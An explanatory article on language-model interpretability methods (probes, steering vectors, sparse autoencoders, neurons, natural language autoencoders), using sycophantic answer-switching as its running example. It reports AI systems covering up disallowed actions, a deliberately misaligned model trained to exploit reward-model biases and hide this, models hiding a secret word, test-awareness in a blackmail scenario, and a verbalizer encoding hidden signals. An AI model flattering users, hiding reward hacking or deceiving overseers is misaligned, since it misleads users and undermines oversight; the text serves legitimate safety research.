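# Explaining a model's behaviour through its activations, and how this compares with analysing its parameters

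## Activations, parameters and three questions about a model's behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains such a network through the numbers inside it, whereas an ordinary test records only its answers. These numbers are either activations, which the model computes while processing a particular input, or parameters (also called weights), which are set during training and stay the same for every input. Researchers can start from either to explain why a model behaved as it did, but the methods differ.

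Such explanations are now needed in practice, because AI systems have run cyber exploits against real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives such incidents as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. The team's long-term aim was to explain a network's mechanisms in full, but its current work includes finding the root causes of particular unwanted behaviours.

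### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Braun (2025) describes the stages of this architecture in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each an identifying number. A lookup table maps that number to a vector, usually more than a thousand numbers long. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

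Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions through several heads. Each head computes how much the current position should draw from each earlier one, then adds the information it draws to the current position's stream. The MLP works on each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. Leaving out some normalisation, a layer first replaces the vector *h* at a position with *h* + attention(*h* and the earlier positions), then adds the MLP's output for that new vector. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns these scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

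A single neuron shows the difference between an activation and a parameter. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an MLP neuron as adding *a* · *w* to the residual stream, where *a* is the neuron's activation and *w* is a fixed vector, a column of a weight matrix. The activation *a* may be zero on one prompt and large on the next, but *w* is the same for both. Changing *a* therefore alters one run of the model, whereas changing *w* alters every run in which the neuron is active.

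### One wrong answer and three ways to ask why

Suppose a model correctly picks helium in a multiple-choice science question. When the same question includes the sentence "I believe the answer is (B)", where (B) is hydrogen, the model picks hydrogen. Researchers call this sycophancy, or more narrowly sycophantic agreement. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines it as a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief. Detecting it takes two runs, one with the belief and one without, because agreement that would have happened anyway does not count.

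"Why did it say hydrogen?" can mean which internal state drove this particular answer. Methods that address this question through activations include probes (simple classifiers that predict a property from activations), steering vectors (directions an experimenter adds to the activations to change the output) and activation patching (replacing an activation in one run with the activation from a run on another input). In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied patching to this behaviour in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly once the user had named a wrong option. Then, one layer at a time, they copied the residual stream at the last token from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it.

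In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the replacement began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12, but the answer became readable in the residual stream only after layer 16. So the user's opinion reaches the last position several layers before the model selects an option. A small set of early attention heads carries it there. When Chen and colleagues ablated those heads (removed their contribution), most of the sycophantic agreement disappeared and accuracy on the plain questions barely changed. In the other two models, the signal was spread over more heads.

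The same "why" can also be a question about which weights compute that state. Methods for answering it work on the model's parameters. Some split the weights into parts that each do one job (parameter decomposition), and others score or edit weights directly. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, scored each weight *w* by −*w* · ∂ℓ/∂*w*, where ℓ is the model's loss on a sycophantic answer. A high score predicts that setting *w* to zero will make that answer less likely. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the rest, about one in ten million of the model's weights. Sycophancy fell, even on a dataset and phrasings not used to select the weights, and performance on general tasks stayed close to the original.

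The altered models were also less likely to correct a wrong answer when an expert or a reference work supplied the right one. Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinion in any prompt, and recovered roughly a third of the same 1,000 weights. By comparison, reruns of the sycophancy selection with fresh examples shared 70 to 85 percent. These weights seem to have a more general function, revising an answer in light of what the prompt contains, and the user's mistake is one of the things that triggers it. But the method selects weights by their effect on the answer, so it finds weights that the behaviour depends on without showing that they write the opinion into the residual stream.

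The last question is which training examples produced the tendency. Training data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to a behaviour. Influence functions do this by using gradients to estimate how the model would change if an example were given more or less weight in training. Another approach scores examples by their activations along a direction for the behaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that these vector-based scores worked better than influence functions for filtering out data that made a fine-tuned model more sycophantic.

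The evidence on this question conflicts. A model usually goes through pre-training on general text, fine-tuning on example answers, and then preference training on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Many researchers have blamed the preference stage. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, support this view with results from OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developers released the data and a checkpoint from every stage. They found that the share of cases in which the model abandoned a correct answer under pressure rose from 12 to 32 percent during preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three other tests on the same model and saw rises of only 2 to 4 percentage points at that stage. Across three model families, the fine-tuned checkpoints already scored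 at least 92 percent as high as the preference-trained models.

Differences between the tests probably explain much of this. Blank and colleagues briefly challenged the model's answers to questions it reliably gets right. The closest test in Yang and colleagues' study used a series of escalating rebuttals on mathematical and medical questions, and the fine-tuned OLMo model gave way in about 60 percent of cases before any preference training. Both groups found that another model, Tülu 3, gave way slightly less often after preference training. The answer seems to depend on the training recipe as well as the stage.

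### Correlation, intervention and faithfulness

An activation can track an answer without producing it. Chen and colleagues trained probes on the late attention heads and could identify the sycophantic answer with high accuracy. But with no opinion in the prompt, the same heads encoded the correct answer just as clearly. These heads retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give, and the cause of that choice comes earlier in the computation. A probe can also succeed because a common cause drives both the activation and the answer, or because it detects something incidental, such as the words "I believe".

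An intervention separates these cases. The experimenter changes one quantity, keeps the input and everything upstream fixed, and runs the rest of the model's computation. If the answer changes, the change came through that quantity. The same logic applies to training data. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly each training dataset activates a sycophancy direction, but they note that these scores do not establish causation. Blank and colleagues retrained the model. When a large model, Qwen3-32B, generated the preferred answers and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, generated the rejected ones, the rate of sycophantic agreement was 35 percent. With the labels reversed, it was 0.6 percent. This is causal evidence about the choice of the two models, but it does not identify which examples are responsible. Removing up to 60,000 of the examples that a probe ranked as most suspect had little effect.

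An intervention can cause a behaviour without explaining how the model normally produces it. For example, adding a large enough vector pointing towards the token "B" just before the logits will make the model answer (B) to any question, whether or not the prompt includes an opinion, so the result doesn't show how the model comes to agree with users.

Real cases are harder to spot. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, located attention heads from which a probe could decode sycophantic reversals, and steering those heads reduced the reversals. Chen and colleagues object that work of this kind rarely establishes whether the heads carry the user's opinion or only the answer the model is about to give. To check this in their own work, they added a run with no user opinion, in which they swapped the letters attached to the correct option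 and a wrong one. The model's answer changes here too, but only because it correctly follows the relabelling. The late heads had similar effects in both situations, with a correlation of 0.85 between a head's effect in one and its effect in the other. For the early heads the correlation was 0.26, as one would expect if they are related to the opinion itself.

Even a sound explanation may not hold in every case. The model may also abandon its correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" without naming an alternative. In both cases the model appears to cave in to the user, but only 4 of the 10 most influential early heads are the same as when the user names an alternative, and some of the new ones seem to work by suppressing the original answer.

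Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the causes that operate in the model's natural mechanism, which is the computation the model performs on ordinary inputs when nobody intervenes. A faithful explanation of the hydrogen answer has to name a quantity that the user's stated opinion changes, and that change has to be what changes the answer. The vector pointing towards "B" can change the answer, but the user's opinion does not change the vector. Showing that a model already uses a quantity takes more evidence than showing that intervening on it changes the output.

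### Concepts as directions

Steering vectors and most probes rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes an activation as the sum *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …, where *x*₁ is the strength of feature 1, *W*₁ is its direction, and so on for the other features. Only the step from features to activations is linear, so a feature may still be a complicated function of the text.

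Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false, since some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute, and the evidence depends heavily on how the investigator defines the feature. For example, in a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 percent.

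A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, and a language model has to represent far more concepts than that. In superposition, a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. This causes interference, meaning that when one concept is active, others appear slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a tiny network that had to fit five features into two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon, when each was absent 90 percent of the time.

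*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if at most *k* out of *m* features are active at once, on the order of *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough to store them all and read each one back with a linear probe. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The paper also distinguishes the direction along which a model writes a feature from the direction along which a probe reads it. A probe works when it is nearly at right angles to the directions of the other features, and it need not point in the same direction as its own feature. A probe that detects agreement with the user may therefore make a poor steering vector.

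Researchers disagree about how badly superposition tangles individual neurons. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the classic evidence, which came from an older vision model with architectural faults. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. On the other side, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number, with the largest Gemma 3 model needing about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if individual neurons were clean, the residual stream would still have superposition, because a transformer has many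 more neurons than its stream has dimensions, so the vectors they add cannot all be at right angles.

### Origins

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, froze a model's weights and used gradient descent to find, for each chosen sentence, a vector that made the model produce it when added to the activations. In 2023 Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which needs no such search. It takes the difference between a model's activations on contrasting prompts and adds it while the model runs. Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering in the same year, and Braun treats activation addition and representation engineering as names for one field. Zou and colleagues called their approach top-down because it starts from representations of whole concepts such as honesty, whereas earlier work had tried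 to build up from single neurons and circuits. In 2025 Bushnaq and colleagues, among others, developed parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the originals and trains the pieces so that any one input needs only a few of them. They wanted to describe the computation that turns one feature into another, which a catalogue of directions does not describe.

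## Finding a candidate cause in the activations

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 values, so it computes about 130,000 residual stream values at every token of the hydrogen question. To explain the sycophantic answer, an investigator first needs something specific to test, either a direction or a single unit. Some methods find one by comparing runs that show the behaviour with runs that don't. Others split activations into parts or describe them in words, and the investigator then has to notice which part matters.

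### Difference in means

The simplest method needs two sets of prompts, one that brings out a concept or behaviour and one that does not. The investigator runs the model on both, records the activation *h* at the same layer and token position each time, and subtracts one average from the other:

*v* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *h*(*x*ᵢ⁺) − (1/*n*) Σᵢ *h*(*x*ᵢ⁻)

Here *x*ᵢ⁺ stands for the *n* prompts with the concept and *x*ᵢ⁻ for the *n* prompts without it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used such a contrast to get a direction for a model's suspicion that someone is testing it. They subtracted the model's activations on a matched control prompt from its activations on a prompt stating that it was undergoing testing. The method requires no training, but it does need enough pairs for the average to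 stabilise.

Averaging removes differences that vary at random from pair to pair, but keeps those that appear in every pair. If the positive prompts contain both the concept *c* and some other feature *u*, the contrast is confounded. Then *v* ≈ α*c* + β*u*, and extra pairs only give a more precise estimate of this mixture. In the hydrogen example, adding "I believe the answer is (B)" also makes the prompt longer, introduces the first person and repeats the letter B. If the wrong option is always (B), *v* may be mostly a direction for the letter. A better control prompt has a sentence of the same length that mentions the option without endorsing it, and the letter of the wrong option should change from question to question.

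Even carefully designed prompts influence the vector built from them. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors steered about equally well but pointed in different directions. Each one presumably combines the behaviour with something specific to its prompts, and successful steering does not show which of the two produced the effect.

Braun tested steering vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Two measurements on the prompt pairs predicted which vectors would steer reliably. Vectors worked better when the differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations separated cleanly along *v*. Braun attributes unreliable steering to the model representing the behaviour in a way that no single direction approximates well.

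A direction that steers well may not represent a single concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used gradient descent to find one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is added. Hewitt also found two vectors that steer towards different tasks but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt sees no reason to think that a difference in means is more natural than these artificial vectors, since averages in a high-dimensional space are odd objects too, but accepts that models may use some directions linearly. Calling a direction "the sycophancy direction" is therefore a hypothesis about a particular range of strengths.

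### Linear probes

To train a linear probe, the investigator labels each run of the hydrogen question and others like it by whether the model gave in to the user, then fits a vector *w* and a number *b* so that σ(*w* · *h* + *b*) predicts the label from the activations *h*. Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The vector *w* is the candidate direction.

The probe's weight vector *w* usually differs from the difference in means, *v*. In the simplest case, where both classes form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, the best *w* is proportional to Σ⁻¹*v*, where Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much activations vary within a class along each direction. The probe therefore gives little weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons, even if the class averages differ there. This makes *w* a better detector, but not necessarily a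 better steering vector. A probe also picks up any confound in its labels.

Probes can also go out of date. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) kept training models after fitting probes to them, and the probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. The activations still contained the information, since a linear map (plus a shift) between the old and new activations, fitted without labels, restored the probes' performance.

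Even an up-to-date probe may detect something that the network never uses. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah traced a car detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found that its output spread into a set of neurons for dogs. The joint pattern across the dog neurons therefore carried information about cars, and they concluded that the network was storing "car" there for later neurons to recover. A probe on those neurons could detect cars, but Cammarata now reports that no later part of the network uses the pattern to recognise them.

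In language models, a property that can be read from the activations can also have less influence on the output than another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. When they estimated which features influenced this answer, they found one for "ends in 92" active on the tool's output and one for "ends in 91" left over from the model's earlier calculation. Both influenced the answer, but the second did so more strongly. Someone who had decoded only the activations on the tool's output would have wrongly predicted that the model would report 492.

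### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike the previous two methods, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require the investigator to know what to look for. Anthropic (2023) turned to SAEs after concluding that neurons, which often respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs, were the wrong units for people to study.

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder computes a list of latents, usually many more than the stream has dimensions, as *f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as *ĥ* = *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, where *d*ᵢ is the direction belonging to latent *i*. In the standard version, training minimises

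‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σᵢ |*f*ᵢ|

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second charges for every active latent, so the SAE learns to rebuild each activation from only a few. A larger λ gives shorter lists and poorer copies. The directions *d*ᵢ have a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the charge by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions. (Transcoders are a related kind of network that imitates a layer's computation instead of copying an activation.)

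To find a candidate, the investigator looks for latents that are more active when the behaviour occurs, reads the texts on which each one is most active, and names it. They can then test the direction *d*ᵢ. This requires no labels, but it does require a great many activations, and naming the latents is often difficult. The method also misses anything the SAE fails to reconstruct.

An SAE can miss a concept that is rare in its training text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately misaligned. The model's training data included fake documents about an invented Oxford paper listing 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. An SAE trained on generic text had a latent for one of the biases, chocolate in recipes, but the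 AI agents investigating the model found none for reward-model bias itself, and the SAE did not reliably help them. In an earlier study, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the fake documents.

### Single neurons

A neuron is the easiest candidate to obtain because the model already contains it. The investigator looks for neurons that are active during the behaviour, each of which has a fixed output vector to test. Researchers had largely given up on this approach by 2023. Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer model that year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable.

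In October 2026 Cammarata estimated that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so each neuron has two. The figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the audits behind these figures preliminary and warns against treating the percentages as precise.

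Much of the older evidence concerned what makes a neuron fire. In work from Anthropic's fellowship programme in November, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream, and estimated that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. The automated description of when it fires does not mention the name.

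They reconsidered two other objections. One was that each layer represents concepts in its own way. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The other was that facts are spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong does usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

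Descriptions of neurons can also be accurate enough to predict behaviour. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In a fairly easy test, another model used only a neuron's description to tell text that activated the neuron from random text, and was right 95 percent of the time. In a harder test, the researchers switched the neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage.

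The same study found that keeping only the strongest 8 percent of the model's neuron activations on each token raised its loss by just 2.9 percent. This model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its MLP neurons for any one token. The Gemma 3 models use all their neurons on every token, and inneratom-ai found that they have to keep more of their activations for the same rise in loss, from 21.5 percent in the largest model to 37.9 percent in the smallest.

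The case for learned dictionaries such as SAEs is weaker than it was, because the problem they were meant to solve now looks smaller. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. But trained tools can still be better. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap used no labels to pick neurons for detecting harmful text. These neurons usually did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

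Neurons also have limits. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have several unrelated functions. Attention heads also write to the residual stream, so a concept there may be the sum of many contributions and have no neuron of its own. It makes sense to try neurons first, since they require no extra training, and to use a dictionary when no neuron or small group of neurons fits.

### Natural language autoencoders

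A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a written description of an activation. It consists of two models, a verbalizer that turns the activation into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation comes from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them as follows:

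1. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads snippets of text and writes a short account of what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce this account from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
2. The verbalizer then receives new activations without any accounts. Each activation *h* goes into its prompt in the place where a token's vector would normally be, and the verbalizer writes several descriptions of it.
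3. The reconstructor reads each description *z* and outputs an estimate *ĥ*(*z*).
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖². Through reinforcement learning, it also makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions with a low error, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote after step 1.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. It was 0.3 to 0.4 after the first step and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. The error term does not require the text to be true or even readable. In early runs that skipped the first step, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the score went up.

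Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a reader could use the descriptions to recover facts known in advance. Performance improved over training, although sometimes only slightly (from 83 to 86 percent on one classification test). The researchers also found that the reconstruction score barely fell when they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, so the two models did not seem to be relying on a code hidden in the wording.

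The most persuasive check came from the training data, not the activations. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the reply was in Russian, and the descriptions of the activations referred to Russian well before the reply began and before the prompt mentioned vodka. Changing the drink to champagne didn't change the language of the reply. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in its original language.

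They also tested descriptions by editing them. Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned rabbits. They changed every rabbit-related word to a mouse-related one, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. The model then often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead. The researchers point out that this comparison is confounded, because the vector may just make the word "mouse" more likely without changing any plan.

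A second experiment avoided the problem. The system prompt indicated a reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always gave an even one. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the description produced a vector that led to odd answers more often than a random vector did. Neither word is a number, so a tendency to repeat the edited words cannot explain the change.

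Individual claims in the descriptions are often false. The Opus 4.6 NLA described a text about Korean historical records as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text did not mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93 percent of the claims. Some of the unsupported claims may accurately describe what the model predicted would come next, but invented names and quotations are common.

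A judge that saw only these descriptions could still pick the true continuation of the text out of ten options at least 96 percent of the time. Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate stayed roughly constant in theirs.

A false description can still score well on reconstruction if it is informative. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in one NLA's descriptions, one at a time, and found that only about 2 percent of the changes made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction. The true figure is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. But the score seems to depend mainly on the gist, and probes recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the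 gist.

Dingeto then trained small NLAs on artificial texts whose contents were fully known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer came to use false details as signals to the reconstructor. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not trained with that verbalizer, most of these details no longer affected the reconstruction, but true claims still did. Paraphrasing might well not expose such a code, since a paraphrase normally keeps the names and stated facts.

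*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence may contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly describing what the activation does. Accurate information can also earn no reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly says that it points either east or west. The average of those two directions is zero, as is the average of all four, so the reconstructor's best estimate doesn't improve. Lek and colleagues therefore trained the reconstructor to remove noise from a copy of the activation, a task in which ruling out north and south does help. Descriptions trained this way remained about as useful, and false or unsupported claims increased less.

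NLAs did better than SAEs on the misaligned version of Haiku 3.5. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause of the model's behaviour without any training data, and some of the NLA's descriptions even named the invented Oxford study. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained traces of the fake documents. Some of what it wrote may have come from those weights rather than from the activation it was given.

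NLAs also take a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma-3-27B by reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a long conversation is impractical. NLAs work best for generating hypotheses to test with other methods.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can also help to name a direction found in some other way. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the activations of original models from those of versions fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. For most of these models, the NLA's description of the difference revealed the word. When they built vectors by adding and subtracting words, as in an analogy, the descriptions mostly named the result and rarely the subtracted word. An NLA's description might therefore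 reveal an unwanted concept in the positive prompts of a contrast but miss one in the control prompts.

### Layer and token position

The results of all these methods depend on which layer's activations they read. In Llama, the user's opinion reaches the last token several layers before the answer is readable there. Contrasting prompts at layer 13 would therefore be more likely to give a direction for the opinion, and doing so at layer 20 would probably give one for the chosen answer. Similarly, an NLA for the misaligned Haiku 3.5 mentioned reward models when it read a layer just before the middle, but NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases and not the idea connecting them.

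The choice of token matters just as much. In the couplet, the researchers read the plan to rhyme at the line break, before the second line had begun. In the odd-number experiment, the information about the reward was strong at the closing bracket of a tag in the system prompt. Sampling positions at random can miss such places. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 in a scenario that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, and described the activations at 50 random tokens from each response, out of thousands. Suspicion of a test appeared less often in these descriptions than in the model's own written reasoning, and there was no sign of it even at tokens right next to a written suspicion. Failing to find a concept at a few positions is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent it. Searching every layer and token creates a different problem, because with thousands of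 candidates some will match the behaviour by chance. The chosen candidate therefore needs testing on prompts that were not used in the search.

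## Applying a steering vector and measuring its effect

To test a candidate direction, an investigator changes the activations along it and checks the output. If the direction is supposed to represent agreement with the user, they can add it to the activations when the hydrogen question contains no opinion, and see whether the model picks hydrogen. They can also remove it when the prompt includes the opinion, and see whether the model goes back to helium.

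### Adding, removing and clamping

Addition replaces the activation *h* at a chosen layer with

*h* + α*v*

where *v* is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes away from it. Addition tests sufficiency, meaning whether more of the direction is enough to produce the behaviour.

Removal, a form of ablation, subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *v*. The amount of *v* in *h* is *k* = (*h* · *v*)/(*v* · *v*), so the new activation is

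*h* − *kv*

This tests necessity, meaning whether the behaviour needs the direction.

Clamping sets the amount of *v* to a chosen value *c* on every input:

*h* + (*c* − *k*)*v*

Removal is the special case of clamping where *c* is zero. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, so one that started with more of *v* than another still has more afterwards. Clamping gives every activation the same amount of *v*, so it tests the effect of that particular amount.

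As a simple example, suppose a model's activations have only two numbers. The mean activation is (3, 1) on prompts that show the behaviour and (1, 0) on control prompts, so the difference is *v* = (2, 1). A new activation is *h* = (1, 2). The output score is *h*₁ − *h*₂, and the behaviour appears when the score is above zero.

| Operation | New activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | (1, 2) | −1 |
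| Add *v* (α = 1) | (3, 3) | 0 |
| Add 2*v* (α = 2) | (5, 4) | 1 |
| Remove *v* | (−0.6, 1.2) | −1.8 |
| Clamp to 0.4 | (0.2, 1.6) | −1.4 |

Since *h* · *v* = 4 and *v* · *v* = 5, the projection of *h* onto *v* is 0.8*v*. Subtracting 0.8 × (2, 1) from *h* removes this component and leaves (−0.6, 1.2).

The last row shows that zero is not always neutral. The average control activation, (1, 0), contains 0.4 of *v*, so removing *v* completely takes the activation below the level of an ordinary control prompt. An investigator who wants to know what the model would do without the concept in the prompt should clamp to 0.4 instead.

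Each unit of strength raises the score by exactly 1 here because the score is a linear function of *h*. The later layers of a real model are not linear, so the investigator has to measure the response.

### Measuring the response

A strength of 1 means different things in different studies. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, multiplied the raw difference in means by the strength and added the result at the last token only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes adding vectors at every token, sometimes in several layers, and gives strengths as a fraction of the residual stream's average norm. The same strength can have different effects at different layers. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), one set of coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24 of a 2-billion-parameter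 model as at layer 22, and the model's output became incoherent when it was steered at layer 24.

For this reason, experimenters normally try a range of strengths in both directions and check the quality of the text at each one. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) did this using strengths from −5 to 5 with 13 models summarising chats, news stories and scientific papers. The vectors controlled sentiment, topic and readability well at moderate strengths. Beyond 2 in either direction, the models began to invent facts that suited the vector, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with it. An experimenter who only counted positive words might have mistaken either failure for successful steering.

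Measuring other properties of the text can also show that a vector changes more than the property it is named for. In one model, Qwen3-32B, steering towards toxicity made the summaries more negative, but steering towards negative sentiment did not make them noticeably more toxic.

An average over many prompts can hide opposite effects, so Tan and colleagues measured each prompt separately. Each prompt was a question with two options, one of which showed the behaviour. They subtracted the other option's logit from that option's logit at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope of this line steerability. A prompt with a negative slope is anti-steerable, because the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour. If a vector raises the logit difference by 3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the others, the average change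 is +0.5, which could be mistaken for a weak but consistent effect.

### Why the response is often S-shaped or abrupt

Doubling the strength rarely doubles the change in a model's behaviour. Often almost nothing happens at first, then the behaviour changes quickly, and then it levels off. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain this shape by treating the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, for example that it should answer as a narcissist or that it should not. In Bayesian reasoning, the odds of a hypothesis are its prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Their proposal is that example answers in the prompt act as evidence, while steering changes the prior odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

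log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* + *s*α + *gN*ʳ

Here *p* is the probability of an answer that fits the concept, *b* is the starting log odds, *s* is the effect of one unit of steering strength, and *N* is the number of examples in the prompt. The constants *g* and *r* describe how quickly the evidence builds up, and *r* is below 1 because each new example adds less than the one before.

The log odds rise linearly with α, but the probability rises unevenly. If *b* = −4, *s* = 2 and the prompt contains no examples, strengths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 give probabilities of about 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. The first unit of strength adds 10 percentage points and the second adds 38. With two options, the log odds equal the logit difference that Tan and colleagues use, so they could reasonably fit a straight line.

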